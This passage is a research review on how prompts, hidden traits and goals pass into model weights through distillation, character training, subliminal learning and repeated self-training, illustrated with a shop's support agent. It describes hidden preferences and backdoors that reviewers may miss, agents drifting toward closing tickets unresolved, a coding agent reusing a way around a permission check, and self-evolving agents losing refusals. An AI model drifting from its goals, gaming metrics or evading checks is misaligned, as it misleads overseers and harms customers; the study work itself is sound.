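In all six cases, the trained model without the prompt did better than the original model with it. Ordinary distillation was enough to produce this effect, and in one row it did slightly better than OPCD.

The row with the most dramatic gain is the hardest to interpret. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question scores about 50%, so a score of 30.7% suggests a problem other than poor judgement. The small Llama model may often have refused to classify hateful text or failed to answer in the required format. If so, much of the gain came from getting the model to answer at all. The medical results don't have this oddity, so they are better evidence that a prompt's effect on the quality of answers can move into the weights.

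The scoring method also favours the trained models. Ye and colleagues saved a version of each trained model every two steps and averaged the three best test scores, but the prompted model had no versions to choose from. With 500 questions, chance typically moves a score by about two points. Selection might therefore explain part of a four-point lead over the prompted model, but it is unlikely to explain a ten-point lead.

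These tests measured how a model behaved, but not whether it was pursuing a goal. They are evidence that the shop's agent could keep closing tickets quickly after the operator deletes the instruction, but not that it would look for another way to reach that goal if closing tickets stopped working.

### Why the trained model can exceed the prompted one

The trained model's lead over the prompted one suggests that training did more than store a copy of the prompt in the weights. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar lead in another experiment to the extra training data. The student trains on thousands of questions that the original model never saw. It receives only the teacher's probabilities, not the correct answers, but it can still learn how the prompt applies to many cases.

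Reverse KL may also make the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely answer. If the teacher gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, such a student will give it more often than that. It will also be wrong more often than the teacher when the teacher's most likely answer is wrong. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would not have this advantage, so this effect is at most part of the explanation.

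The experiment with extra training data is closer to the shop's reflections because it used notes that a model had written for itself. The model attempted a series of problems, wrote general lessons from each attempt without seeing the correct answers, and collected the lessons in its context. OPCD then trained the lessons' effect into the weights. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems was 75.0% at first, 77.6% with the lessons in its context, and 79.7% after training, with the lessons removed from the context. In Frozen Lake, a small game about reaching a target while avoiding holes, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 6.3% to 20.2% with its lessons and to 26.5% after training.

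One of the published Frozen Lake lessons includes the statement "the goal is to reach the 'G' cell" and wrongly calls the holes walls. So the text that this method trains into the weights can include a goal statement from a model's own notes, and nobody had to correct the notes first. But the lessons also contained rules and tactics, and the scores don't measure how much the goal statement contributed.

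The best evidence that the weights do not hold a mere copy of the text comes from experiments with smaller models. When Ye and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter model's lessons into the smaller models' context, accuracy could fall. When they instead gave the same lessons to the large model and trained the smaller ones to imitate it, the smaller models' accuracy rose.

An operator therefore has no fixed wording to look for once a prompt has been trained in. The prompt's effect also depends on the questions used in training. If the shop distilled its ticket instruction using mostly questions about late parcels, the agent might become brisk about parcels but remain patient with complaints, even though the instruction didn't distinguish between them.

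Training a prompt into a model's weights doesn't have to make the model much worse at following other instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required length, the Frozen Lake model scored 67.3% before training, 67.1% after OPCD and 65.1% after ordinary distillation. But length requirements don't conflict with a trained-in goal, so these scores don't show how the model handles a new instruction that does.

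### A prompt can act as a reward

Self-distillation fine-tuning uses almost the same procedure to teach a model from examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's answer to each question and ask it to respond in its own way. The student gets only the question. Unlike a fixed system prompt, the teacher's context changes with every question.

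Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody wrote down. Suppose training maximizes a reward r but has to keep the new model close to the current one, π_k, with a penalty of strength β. The best new model, π*, is then proportional to π_k · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y, x) = β [ log π*(y | x) − log π_k(y | x) ] + a constant

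Normally π* is unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the expert's answer in its context already behaves approximately like π*. The factor β and the constant make no difference to which behaviour is best, so the reward becomes

r(y, x, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π_k(y | x)

In other words, the model earns a reward for whatever the context makes more probable. They derived this for expert answers, but the algebra also works for an instruction. The shop's agent from earlier closes a doubtful ticket with probability 0.8 under its instruction and 0.4 without it, and otherwise asks the customer a question. The instruction "resolve as many tickets as possible" therefore implies a reward of ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69, for closing the ticket and ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, for asking. If the teacher stays fixed, both rewards shrink to zero as the student approaches the teacher's behaviour.

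The derivation assumes that the context produces nearly ideal behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a task where Qwen2.5-7B had to choose the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% with an expert's answer in its context. A perfect score is weaker evidence when the model can see the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in every one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a divergence of 0.68 nats, than a model fine-tuned on the expert answers in the usual way, with 1.26. A vague goal like the shop's has no expert answer, so the prompted behaviour may be far from ideal, and training would still copy it.

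In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn. The model kept its performance on earlier tasks when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved to the next task. SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages also declined gradually. If self-distillation protects goals as it protects skills, an operator who uses it can't rely on later training to remove an old goal.

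The best settings are still uncertain. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but got the best results with forward KL. Ye and colleagues found that updating the teacher along with the student could make training unstable. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, accuracy was 18.8% with the changing teacher and 53.9% with a fixed one. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this instability by using a moving average of the student's recent weights as the teacher, which makes the teacher change more slowly.

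Doc-to-LoRA removes the training run for each new context. Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI trained a separate network of 309 million parameters to read a text and output a LoRA adapter that approximates the result of context distillation. The network produces an adapter in less than a second, while ordinary context distillation with generated questions took more than 100 seconds. On SQuAD, a model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its context. The experiments mainly tested facts in documents, but one put the question into the adapter and left the document in the context, which is closer to putting an instruction into the adapter. The replies contained 58.7% of the wording of the correct answers on average, but they were very long, so some may have included the answer only by restating the document. It is still uncertain how well such an adapter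 would make a model pursue a goal stated in a prompt.

### Training in a character

Companies use related methods to give their models values and a personality. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* says that Anthropic first added a character training stage with Claude 3. In late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Anthropic confirmed that it had used supervised training to make its models follow the document. In this case, the weights held much of the document's wording as well as its effect on the model's behavior.

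Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of such a process in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious personas and one devoted to human flourishing. They then trained these personas into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage is a form of distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. A method called direct preference optimization then teaches the model to prefer the in-character reply y⁺ to its own ordinary reply y⁻, using the loss

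L = − log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the in-character reply gains probability relative to the ordinary one. Maiya and colleagues added two smaller terms for stability and generalization.

The teacher's system prompt describes an assistant whose goals are to express its main traits and which is strongly driven to achieve them. The researchers also start the teacher's reasoning with a sentence about furthering those goals. Neither the system prompt nor this sentence appears in the training data, which contains only user prompts and replies.

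In the second stage, the partly trained model writes its own training data. For each persona, it answers ten questions about itself 1,000 times each. One question asks for a diary entry that future versions of the model will recall, and another asks about the model's true purpose. The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution is in the system prompt while the model writes, but the training program removes the constitution before fine-tuning the model on the results. The same thing could happen by accident with the shop's reflections.

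These self-descriptions included details that were not in the constitution. A Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Maiya and colleagues suspect that these added details help the model learn the character, but they did not test how much the amount or variety of the data matters.

To avoid relying on the models' descriptions of themselves, the researchers had each model silently choose one of two traits to express, then used another model to judge which it had chosen. After training with the loving constitution, the three models ranked about 150 traits much more similarly, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also avoided traits opposed to those in their constitutions. The training therefore affected traits well beyond those in the ten or so statements that the researchers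 wrote.

This training could also affect the models' answers to factual questions. The malicious constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, and Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after training with it. The training data contained subtly wrong answers, so the model may have learned to give wrong answers without aiming to mislead people. Maiya and colleagues describe the other changes as minimal, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona.

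### Trained character against a system prompt

Maiya and colleagues then compared trained characters with characters specified by a system prompt. They added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only", to 500 user prompts and used a classifier to identify which of the eleven personas had written each reply. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant's tone. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, was much more robust than a prompt in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Trained models kept their character best on average, and the full two-stage process did better than the first stage alone.

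A second test measured what the self-written data contributed. The original model answered a question in its usual tone, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when every identification is correct. It also shows whether another model judged the trained or the prompted reply more coherent in a separate comparison without adversarial instructions.

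| Model | F1 after the first stage | F1 after both stages | Trained reply judged more coherent than prompted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% |

The robustness test is better evidence for migration than for entrenchment. About half of the eight instructions ask the model to be natural or true to itself, and a model whose normal manner is now sarcastic can obey these by being sarcastic. Only the others, which ask for a neutral style or for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, clearly conflict with the trained character, so an average over all eight mixes the two cases.

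The advantage of training may also be smaller in larger models. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt gave GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did. One reader doubted this because of Maiya and colleagues' results in *Open Character Training*, and asked whether larger models simply follow system prompts better. This is plausible, since all the models in *Open Character Training* had fewer than 10 billion parameters. If so, prompts may be less fragile in large models than those experiments suggest, but this wouldn't make the trained characters any less real.

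Training a character into the weights seems fairly easy. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), who worked on the project with Maiya and colleagues, writes that the hard part is making the data match the developer's intentions. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a small replication, left the system prompt out of only half of the training dialogues, and 84% of the trained model's responses still kept the character without it. *Character training side effects* reports that most character-trained models acquired the intended values, but with side effects, and that prompting could have different side effects.

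A trained character can fade when the model does a different kind of work. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports an independent test of ten of the published personas. In ordinary chat, the classifier identified them about as well as Maiya and colleagues had reported, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.94. When the same models worked as agents, with a long system prompt and a set of tools, and had to send an email, the scores for the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing among eleven personas would give about 0.09, so the character had weakened but not vanished. In a follow-up experiment, the agent setting accounted for most of the drop and the email format for some of it.

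The shop's agent also works with tools and writes to customers. If the operator had trained a goal into it through chat conversations, the goal might be obvious in a chat test but much weaker in real work. If the goal had instead come from records of agent work, a reviewer who only chatted with the model might find little sign of it.

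## How a prompted goal passes into training data unnoticed

Developers who distil a prompt on purpose choose questions that bring out its effect, but a goal can also enter the weights unintentionally, through training text that seems unrelated to it. Suppose the shop's operator deletes every reflection that mentions ticket counts and trains the agent only on routine replies about delivery dates and parcel sizes. The agent still had the ticket instruction in its prompt when it wrote those replies. Experiments since 2025 have found that training on such replies can be enough to transfer a simple preference, though the result depends heavily on the training method.

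### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment, which several groups have since repeated, has four steps:

1. A model receives a system prompt that gives it a trait, such as a love of owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers.
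4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without the owl prompt. The researchers then ask it to name its favourite animal.

In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that prefers owls receives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and adds 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A reader could not detect the preference in that list, yet students trained on such lists often start to prefer the teacher's animal.

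Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with a love of cats as the trait. Before training on the numbers, the model named the cat in 2.0% of its answers; afterward, it did so in 67.7%, averaged over six runs. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for hidden references to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard character code.

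The trait can also be a writing style. One teacher had a prompt about loving haiku, and its student, when asked about a river, replied with a three-line poem. The student of a teacher with a pirate prompt introduced itself as a rum-drinking captain. These cases are closer to the shop's problem than a favourite animal is, because the trait appeared in replies to unrelated questions.

Numbers can carry a trait because the system prompt slightly changes the probability of every token the teacher writes, including digits. Blank and colleagues measured the loss of the untrained model on the cat teacher's numbers. It was 0.727 per token without the cat prompt and about 0.586 with it. The difference of 0.141 makes a typical token only 15% more probable under the prompt. But over a reply of 40 tokens the differences add up to 5.6, so a typical reply is about 280 times as probable with the prompt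 as without it. (Some of this may come from having any system prompt at all, because the comparison had none.)

When the data file leaves out the prompt, the student starts with a higher loss than it would with the prompt, and training reduces that loss by changing the weights. Inoculation prompting is a method of keeping traits out of the weights by stating them in the prompt during training.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why it matters that teacher and student start from the same weights. The two models share meaningless connections, so data that is meaningless in itself can still carry information about the teacher to the student. For example, raising the probability of "owl" in one model also raised the probability of "087". Such pairs can't be the whole explanation, because transfer continued when researchers removed the linked numbers from the data.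 Later work found most of the signal at a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

### The system prompt as a steering vector

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A system prompt changes these numbers. Blank and colleagues propose that a prompt such as "You love cats" changes them in nearly the same way whatever the question is, so adding one fixed steering vector has much the same effect as the prompt. They define two vectors:

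v_teacher = average over x of [ h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = average over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here x is a request to continue a list of numbers, and h is the residual stream at the point where the reply begins. The teacher vector measures the effect of the prompt with the weights held fixed, and the student vector measures the effect of training with the prompt held fixed. If the two vectors point in the same direction, changing the weights through training has had roughly the same effect as adding the prompt to the context.

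They compare the directions using cosine similarity:

cos(v_teacher, v_student) = (v_teacher · v_student) / ( |v_teacher| |v_student| )

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 10,000 number lists per trait and computed the similarity at intervals during the first 1,000 steps. It rose steadily, but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Vectors for different traits also share a component because they all come from number lists. After the researchers subtracted this component, the vectors of matching teachers and students were still similar, while the similarity for mismatched pairs was typically near 0.

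Similarity doesn't show that the vector causes the trait, so Blank and colleagues also intervened on it. With u as the student vector scaled to length 1, they replaced the student's activations with

h′ = h_student − (h_student · u) u + (h_base · u) u

This undoes what training changed along that one direction and leaves every other direction unchanged. It removed over half of the trait. Adding the student vector to the untrained model produced the trait. The result was clearer for the teacher. Removing the teacher vector while the prompted teacher wrote its number lists left them transferring almost none of the trait.

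The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the researchers found a correlation of 0.752 between how well the teacher vector could make an untrained model prefer the animal and how often a trained student named it. The vectors for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had no effect, and the corresponding students didn't acquire the preference either. Peacocks were an exception at first. Their vector worked well, but the student needed ten passes over the data instead of two to learn the preference. Blank and colleagues conclude that a prompt does not transfer if a single vector approximates it poorly. But the prompts that failed were just as simple as the ones that worked, so this is only indirect evidence about complicated instructions.

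Training adds the vector because the gradient from the teacher's data has a small but consistent component in the vector's direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly describes the student drifting along a trait's direction as training accumulates, and tests this account on malicious responses as well as animals. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found further support in a model that also processes images. Students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated pictures as slightly closer to pictures of the teacher's trait. Adding one constant vector to the untrained model produced a larger shift of the same kind.

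A student can also learn a vector that has no visible effect. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too, without acquiring any recognizable trait. So a reviewer who finds no trait in a student's behaviour can't conclude that the hidden signal left the student's weights unchanged.

### Limits and the dispute over low-rank training

The effect nearly disappears when the student is a different model. In tests by Blank and colleagues, numbers from a Qwen teacher did not reliably transfer its preferences to an OLMo student, or the other way round. Training on numbers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher raised cat answers by 65.7 points in a copy of the same model, but changed them by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes. An agent that trains on its own logs is therefore the most exposed, because teacher and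 student have the same weights.

The single vector also does not explain the whole effect, as the incomplete removal shows. In these experiments, the effect appeared with LoRA adapters but not when the researchers trained all the weights in any of three models. It also did not appear with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas the usual method, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The researchers think that in plain SGD, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the weak signal.

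Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and called the whole effect an unstable by-product of LoRA. They varied the adapter's rank, which is the width of its two thin grids. Their cat students named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, rising to 39.0% at rank 8 and falling to 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

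Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depended on the rest of the prompt. They trained the student with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model it is Qwen. At rank 8, the student named cats in 39.0% of answers with that prompt and 2.6% without a system prompt. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. When the preference was for wolves, a default prompt naming ChatGPT worked much better than the Qwen version (97.9% against 20.8% at rank 8).

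A test for migration that removes the shop's whole system prompt could therefore miss a hidden preference. The preference might disappear with the prompt, then return once a new prompt began with the same words, such as the shop's name and the agent's role. A test that deletes only the sentence stating the goal would be less likely to miss it.

The two groups agree on more than the title of the second paper suggests. Both found transfer with small adapters and none with full fine-tuning, and both traced most of it to a single direction. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the strongest direction in the adapter's weight change alone recovered most of the effect at ranks below 64. The groups disagree about SGD, which Nief and colleagues found to work about as well as the usual optimizer, and about what the fragility of the transfer means. Blank and colleagues see subliminal learning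 as the visible part of a more general process, because students of steered teachers still moved towards the steering vector, though more weakly, when all the weights were trained.

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that much of the dispute came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, at every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the upside-down U disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 number lists, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when all its weights were trained. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when the student was given 500,000 lists.

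| Student's training | Blank and colleagues | Nief and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, about 10,000 examples | Transfer | Transfer, strongest at middle ranks | Transfer, strongest at the lowest ranks |
| All weights, 10,000 to 25,800 examples | None | None | Almost none |
| All weights, 500,000 examples | Not tested | Not tested | Strong transfer |
| Adapter with plain SGD | None | About as strong as with the usual method | Transfer, given 100,000 different examples |

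The examples had to differ from one another. With plain SGD and the same number of training steps, 100,000 lists transferred the preference but 10,000 lists repeated 30 times did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a small set of lists, while a large set is easier to fit by adopting the one small shift that makes all of them more probable. A low rank also favours simple solutions, as do penalties that keep the new weights close to the old ones. These penalties strengthened the transfer as well, though an operator might add one to stop the agent from changing in unexpected ways.

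The 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues reported each setting at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes experiments run by AI agents in which high-rank adapters in the first half of the layers transferred preferences better than adapters in all layers. It is still unknown how the choice of layers interacts with rank, learning rate and amount of data.

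### From number lists to ordinary text

The shop's agent writes sentences rather than number lists, but Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning through computer code and through ordinary instructions and answers paraphrased by a teacher with a preference for tigers. In both cases they removed references to the animal, and a single vector again accounted for much of the effect.

In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions while its prompt tells it to favour something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. A judge model that knows the target then removes answers with even subtle signs of the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, sometimes even when their base model differs from the teacher's. But Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint hints in these answers, which people and models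 could often identify by reading them. Customer logs that look innocuous could likewise carry a goal, both through hints that the filter missed and through patterns that only a copy of the same model would pick up.

A prompt can even influence training data that the model did not write. Logit-linear selection starts with existing pairs of replies to a question p, in which r⁺ is the preferred reply and r⁻ the rejected one. It gives each pair a score:

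w = [ log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s) ] − [ log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p) ]

The score is high if the system prompt s makes the model favour the preferred reply more than it would without s. Suppose r⁺ closes a doubtful ticket and r⁻ asks the customer a question. With the probabilities from the shop's earlier example, the score is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 1.79. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a model the preference in s, even though the pairs come from public datasets. The shop's agent might select data in a similar way if it chose old conversations to train on while its ticket instruction was in the prompt, even if human staff had written the replies.

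### A related trait can appear instead

A student doesn't always acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 traits from a category, such as colours, and measured how the training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. For a teacher with trait z and an answer z′, their measure is

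SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [ p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ]

A teacher model that favored emerald could raise its student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". With a teacher that favored vermilion, four shades of red had gained similar amounts by step 50. By the end of training, "red" had gained 10.89 nats of log-probability relative to a control student, "scarlet" had gained 6.21, and "vermilion" had gained only 0.16.

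In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's. Each case had 29 competing answers, so a random ranking would put one of them ahead about 97% of the time. The teacher's trait came first in about a quarter of cases, roughly seven times as often as chance would predict. The ranking is based on growth, so an answer can gain a great deal and still be rare, although Zhao and Zhong report that the general finding held for the final probabilities too.

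Sometimes students pick up the topic of a teacher's prompt but not the attitude toward it. When Amjith and colleagues gave a teacher a prompt about hating cats, its students named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. For other traits, the attitude transferred too. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and in 3% if the teacher hated it.

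### What could pass through the shop's logs

No experiment has tested an instruction like the shop's, so this is an inference. "Resolve as many tickets as possible" plausibly makes most replies brisker and more final, and a single vector could approximate a change that is similar across replies. In the nearest experiment, Blank and colleagues steered a teacher towards concise writing, and students trained on its number lists became more concise. The ticket goal could therefore pass through replies about delivery dates, especially if the shop trained a small adapter on ten thousand or more of them. The diary's sixty reflections are probably too few to carry a hidden signal of this kind, so the risk from the diary lies mainly in its explicit content.

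The refund limit is less likely to pass this way. It requires the agent to act differently at 49 euros than at 51, whereas a constant vector pushes the same way at both amounts. Most replies don't involve a refund, so the rule's average effect on them may be close to nothing. A vague reluctance to give refunds might transfer, but probably not the threshold. However, Amjith and colleagues mention work in which backdoors, a kind of conditional rule where a behaviour appears only after a particular cue, also transferred subliminally. Feng and colleagues suspect that more complex traits may just need higher-rank adapters.

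The limit does appear in the logs of actual refund requests, where the agent stops and asks a human. If an operator removed these conversations as too sensitive for training, they would also remove the examples that teach the rule, but a model could still learn the preference for speed from the other logs. The shop's two instructions also conflict, since asking a human slows a ticket down. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers two colours at once. Relative to a control student, one colour rose and the other fell in 58% of pairs with opposed vectors, compared with 22% of pairs with similar vectors. If goals behave the same way, training on the logs could strengthen the preference for speed and weaken the habit of asking a human.

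Cross-trait transfer also makes the result harder to recognize. The agent might write shorter replies, ask fewer questions or avoid complicated complaints without closing more tickets than before. After the operator changes the goal to customer satisfaction, a prompt that warns the agent not to chase ticket counts could even keep ticket counts as a topic in its new logs, as the cat-hating teacher did with cats. Researchers have had some success recovering a hidden trait from the training data, as in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), or from the adapter itself. But a person reading the shop's logs would probably see only polite answers about parcels.

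## What happens over many rounds of self-training

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once, but the shop trains its agent every week. From the second week on, the agent writing the reflections has already been trained on earlier ones, so a small shift in one round can grow, fade or turn into something else in later rounds.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe this loop in terms borrowed from biology. The agent's behaviour varies, a rule selects which examples to keep, and the next version inherits what those examples contain. They compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, so it isn't passed on. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again. A model trained on that second agent's work may then learn the shortcut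 too.

### How "resolve tickets" can become "close tickets"

Suppose the shop's agent closes 10% of its difficult tickets early, with the customer's problem unsolved, and keeps working on the other 90%. The operator trains it only on records from days with high ticket counts. Early closings are more common on those days, so the filter keeps 90% of them but only 60% of the patient cases. If p is the current share of early closings, and the retrained agent exactly copies the mix in its training data, the next share is

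p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.6(1 − p))

The odds of an early closing, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, every week. After eight weeks, the share has risen from 10% to 74%. With other training data, the same 10% can stay where it is or almost disappear:

| What enters the training data | Early closings after 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of early closings, 60% of patient cases | 14% | 74% |
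| Equal shares of both | 10% | 10% |
| As in the first row, but half the data comes from staff who never close early | 7% | Under 1% |
| 40% of early closings (the filter drops tickets that customers reopened), 60% of patient cases | 7% | Under 1% |

A real agent would not copy the mix so exactly. It might also apply the habit to easy tickets, and with only seven reflections a week, chance could push the share up or down. But the calculation shows why an operator can't predict the size of a shift in week eight from its size in week one alone, since the later size depends on what the filter keeps.

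The instruction was to resolve tickets, but the filter in the first row counts closed ones. Closing an easy ticket means resolving it, but the agent can close a hard ticket without resolving it, and the filter still counts that as a success. The agent may also start to describe any closed ticket as "resolved" in its diary, and the next version then learns to use the word that way. If the operator deletes the instruction in month three, the disposition left in the weights could be to close tickets, an easier goal that the prompt never stated.

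Gong and colleagues call this kind of gradual shift "intent drift", in which successive updates move an agent's working priorities away from its intended goals or constraints. They warn that the studies they cite on it do not by themselves establish drift across updates. Another of their categories covers changes in whatever is used to evaluate the updates. If the shop let its agent decide which tickets counted as resolved, the 90% and 60% in the formula would change from week to week, and an agent that had come to equate closing a ticket with resolving it would approve more and more early closings.

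### Lost safeguards in self-trained models

*Your Agent May Misevolve* provides measurements of models that repeatedly trained themselves. It uses the word misevolution for cases in which an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in ways nobody intended. The researchers tested models from three self-training methods:

| Method | Starting model | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero | Qwen2.5, Base and Coder versions, with 7 and 14 billion parameters | Coding tasks that the model sets for itself and solves, with a program checking the answers |
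| AgentGen | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Planning tasks in environments that a language model invented |
| SEAgent | UI-TARS-7B-DPO, which operates a computer | Tasks built around its own recent failures |

All of them became less safe, although SEAgent declined in most risk categories, not all. The 7-billion-parameter Base model replied safely to 64.0% of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench before self-training and 59.5% afterwards, a difference of only 18 replies. On SALAD-Bench, its score fell from 75.4% to 69.2%, a drop far too large to be due to chance on a test with more than 21,000 requests.

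To see how the decline developed, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Base and Coder models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed curves sloped downwards for both models, and the researchers concluded that the damage builds up gradually. For the other models, they have only before-and-after scores.

The self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers suspect that safety training is so shallow that almost any further training can wear it away. Brief safety training after self-training raised the Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

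The choice of starting models makes these results harder to interpret. A base model has learned to continue text, but has not yet been trained to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Some of the Base model's safe replies may have been safe only because they were confused or off topic. If practice on coding tasks made the model generally better at following instructions, more of its replies to harmful requests would become usable, and its safety score would fall even if it had no safeguards to begin with.

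This objection is weaker for the other two methods. AgentGen started from a model with ordinary assistant training. SEAgent's starting model explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after self-training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites, so it lost habits it already had.

### The same decline with unchanged weights

*Your Agent May Misevolve* found a much larger drop in refusals in an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies after each round. The researchers then put these strategies in its context and asked it to write 160 pieces of malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the requests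 it no longer refused ended in failed attempts.

Deleting the strategy file should restore the agent's earlier refusals. Even with the file in place, a one-sentence instruction to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the agent's refusal rate to 66.9%.

The timing of the decline can differ too. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent with a text memory behaved safely until its safety collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, at some point in the previous ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each check used only ten test questions, so the safety measurements are imprecise, but a single memory entry seems to have had a large effect.

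Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the reason why harmless experience has this effect. They let agents built on seven different models practise on harmless tasks and save what they had learned as text, again with fixed weights. All seven then carried out more harmful requests. To rule out the possibility that a longer prompt was to blame, the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that five of the agents carried out:

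| Model | No saved experience | With saved experience | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved notes on how to do something, either a general routine, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, or a step that is dangerous only in some situations, such as lighting a flame. An agent learns from records of completed tasks how to proceed, but rarely when to stop. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more of these records. Adding records of refusals made them safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

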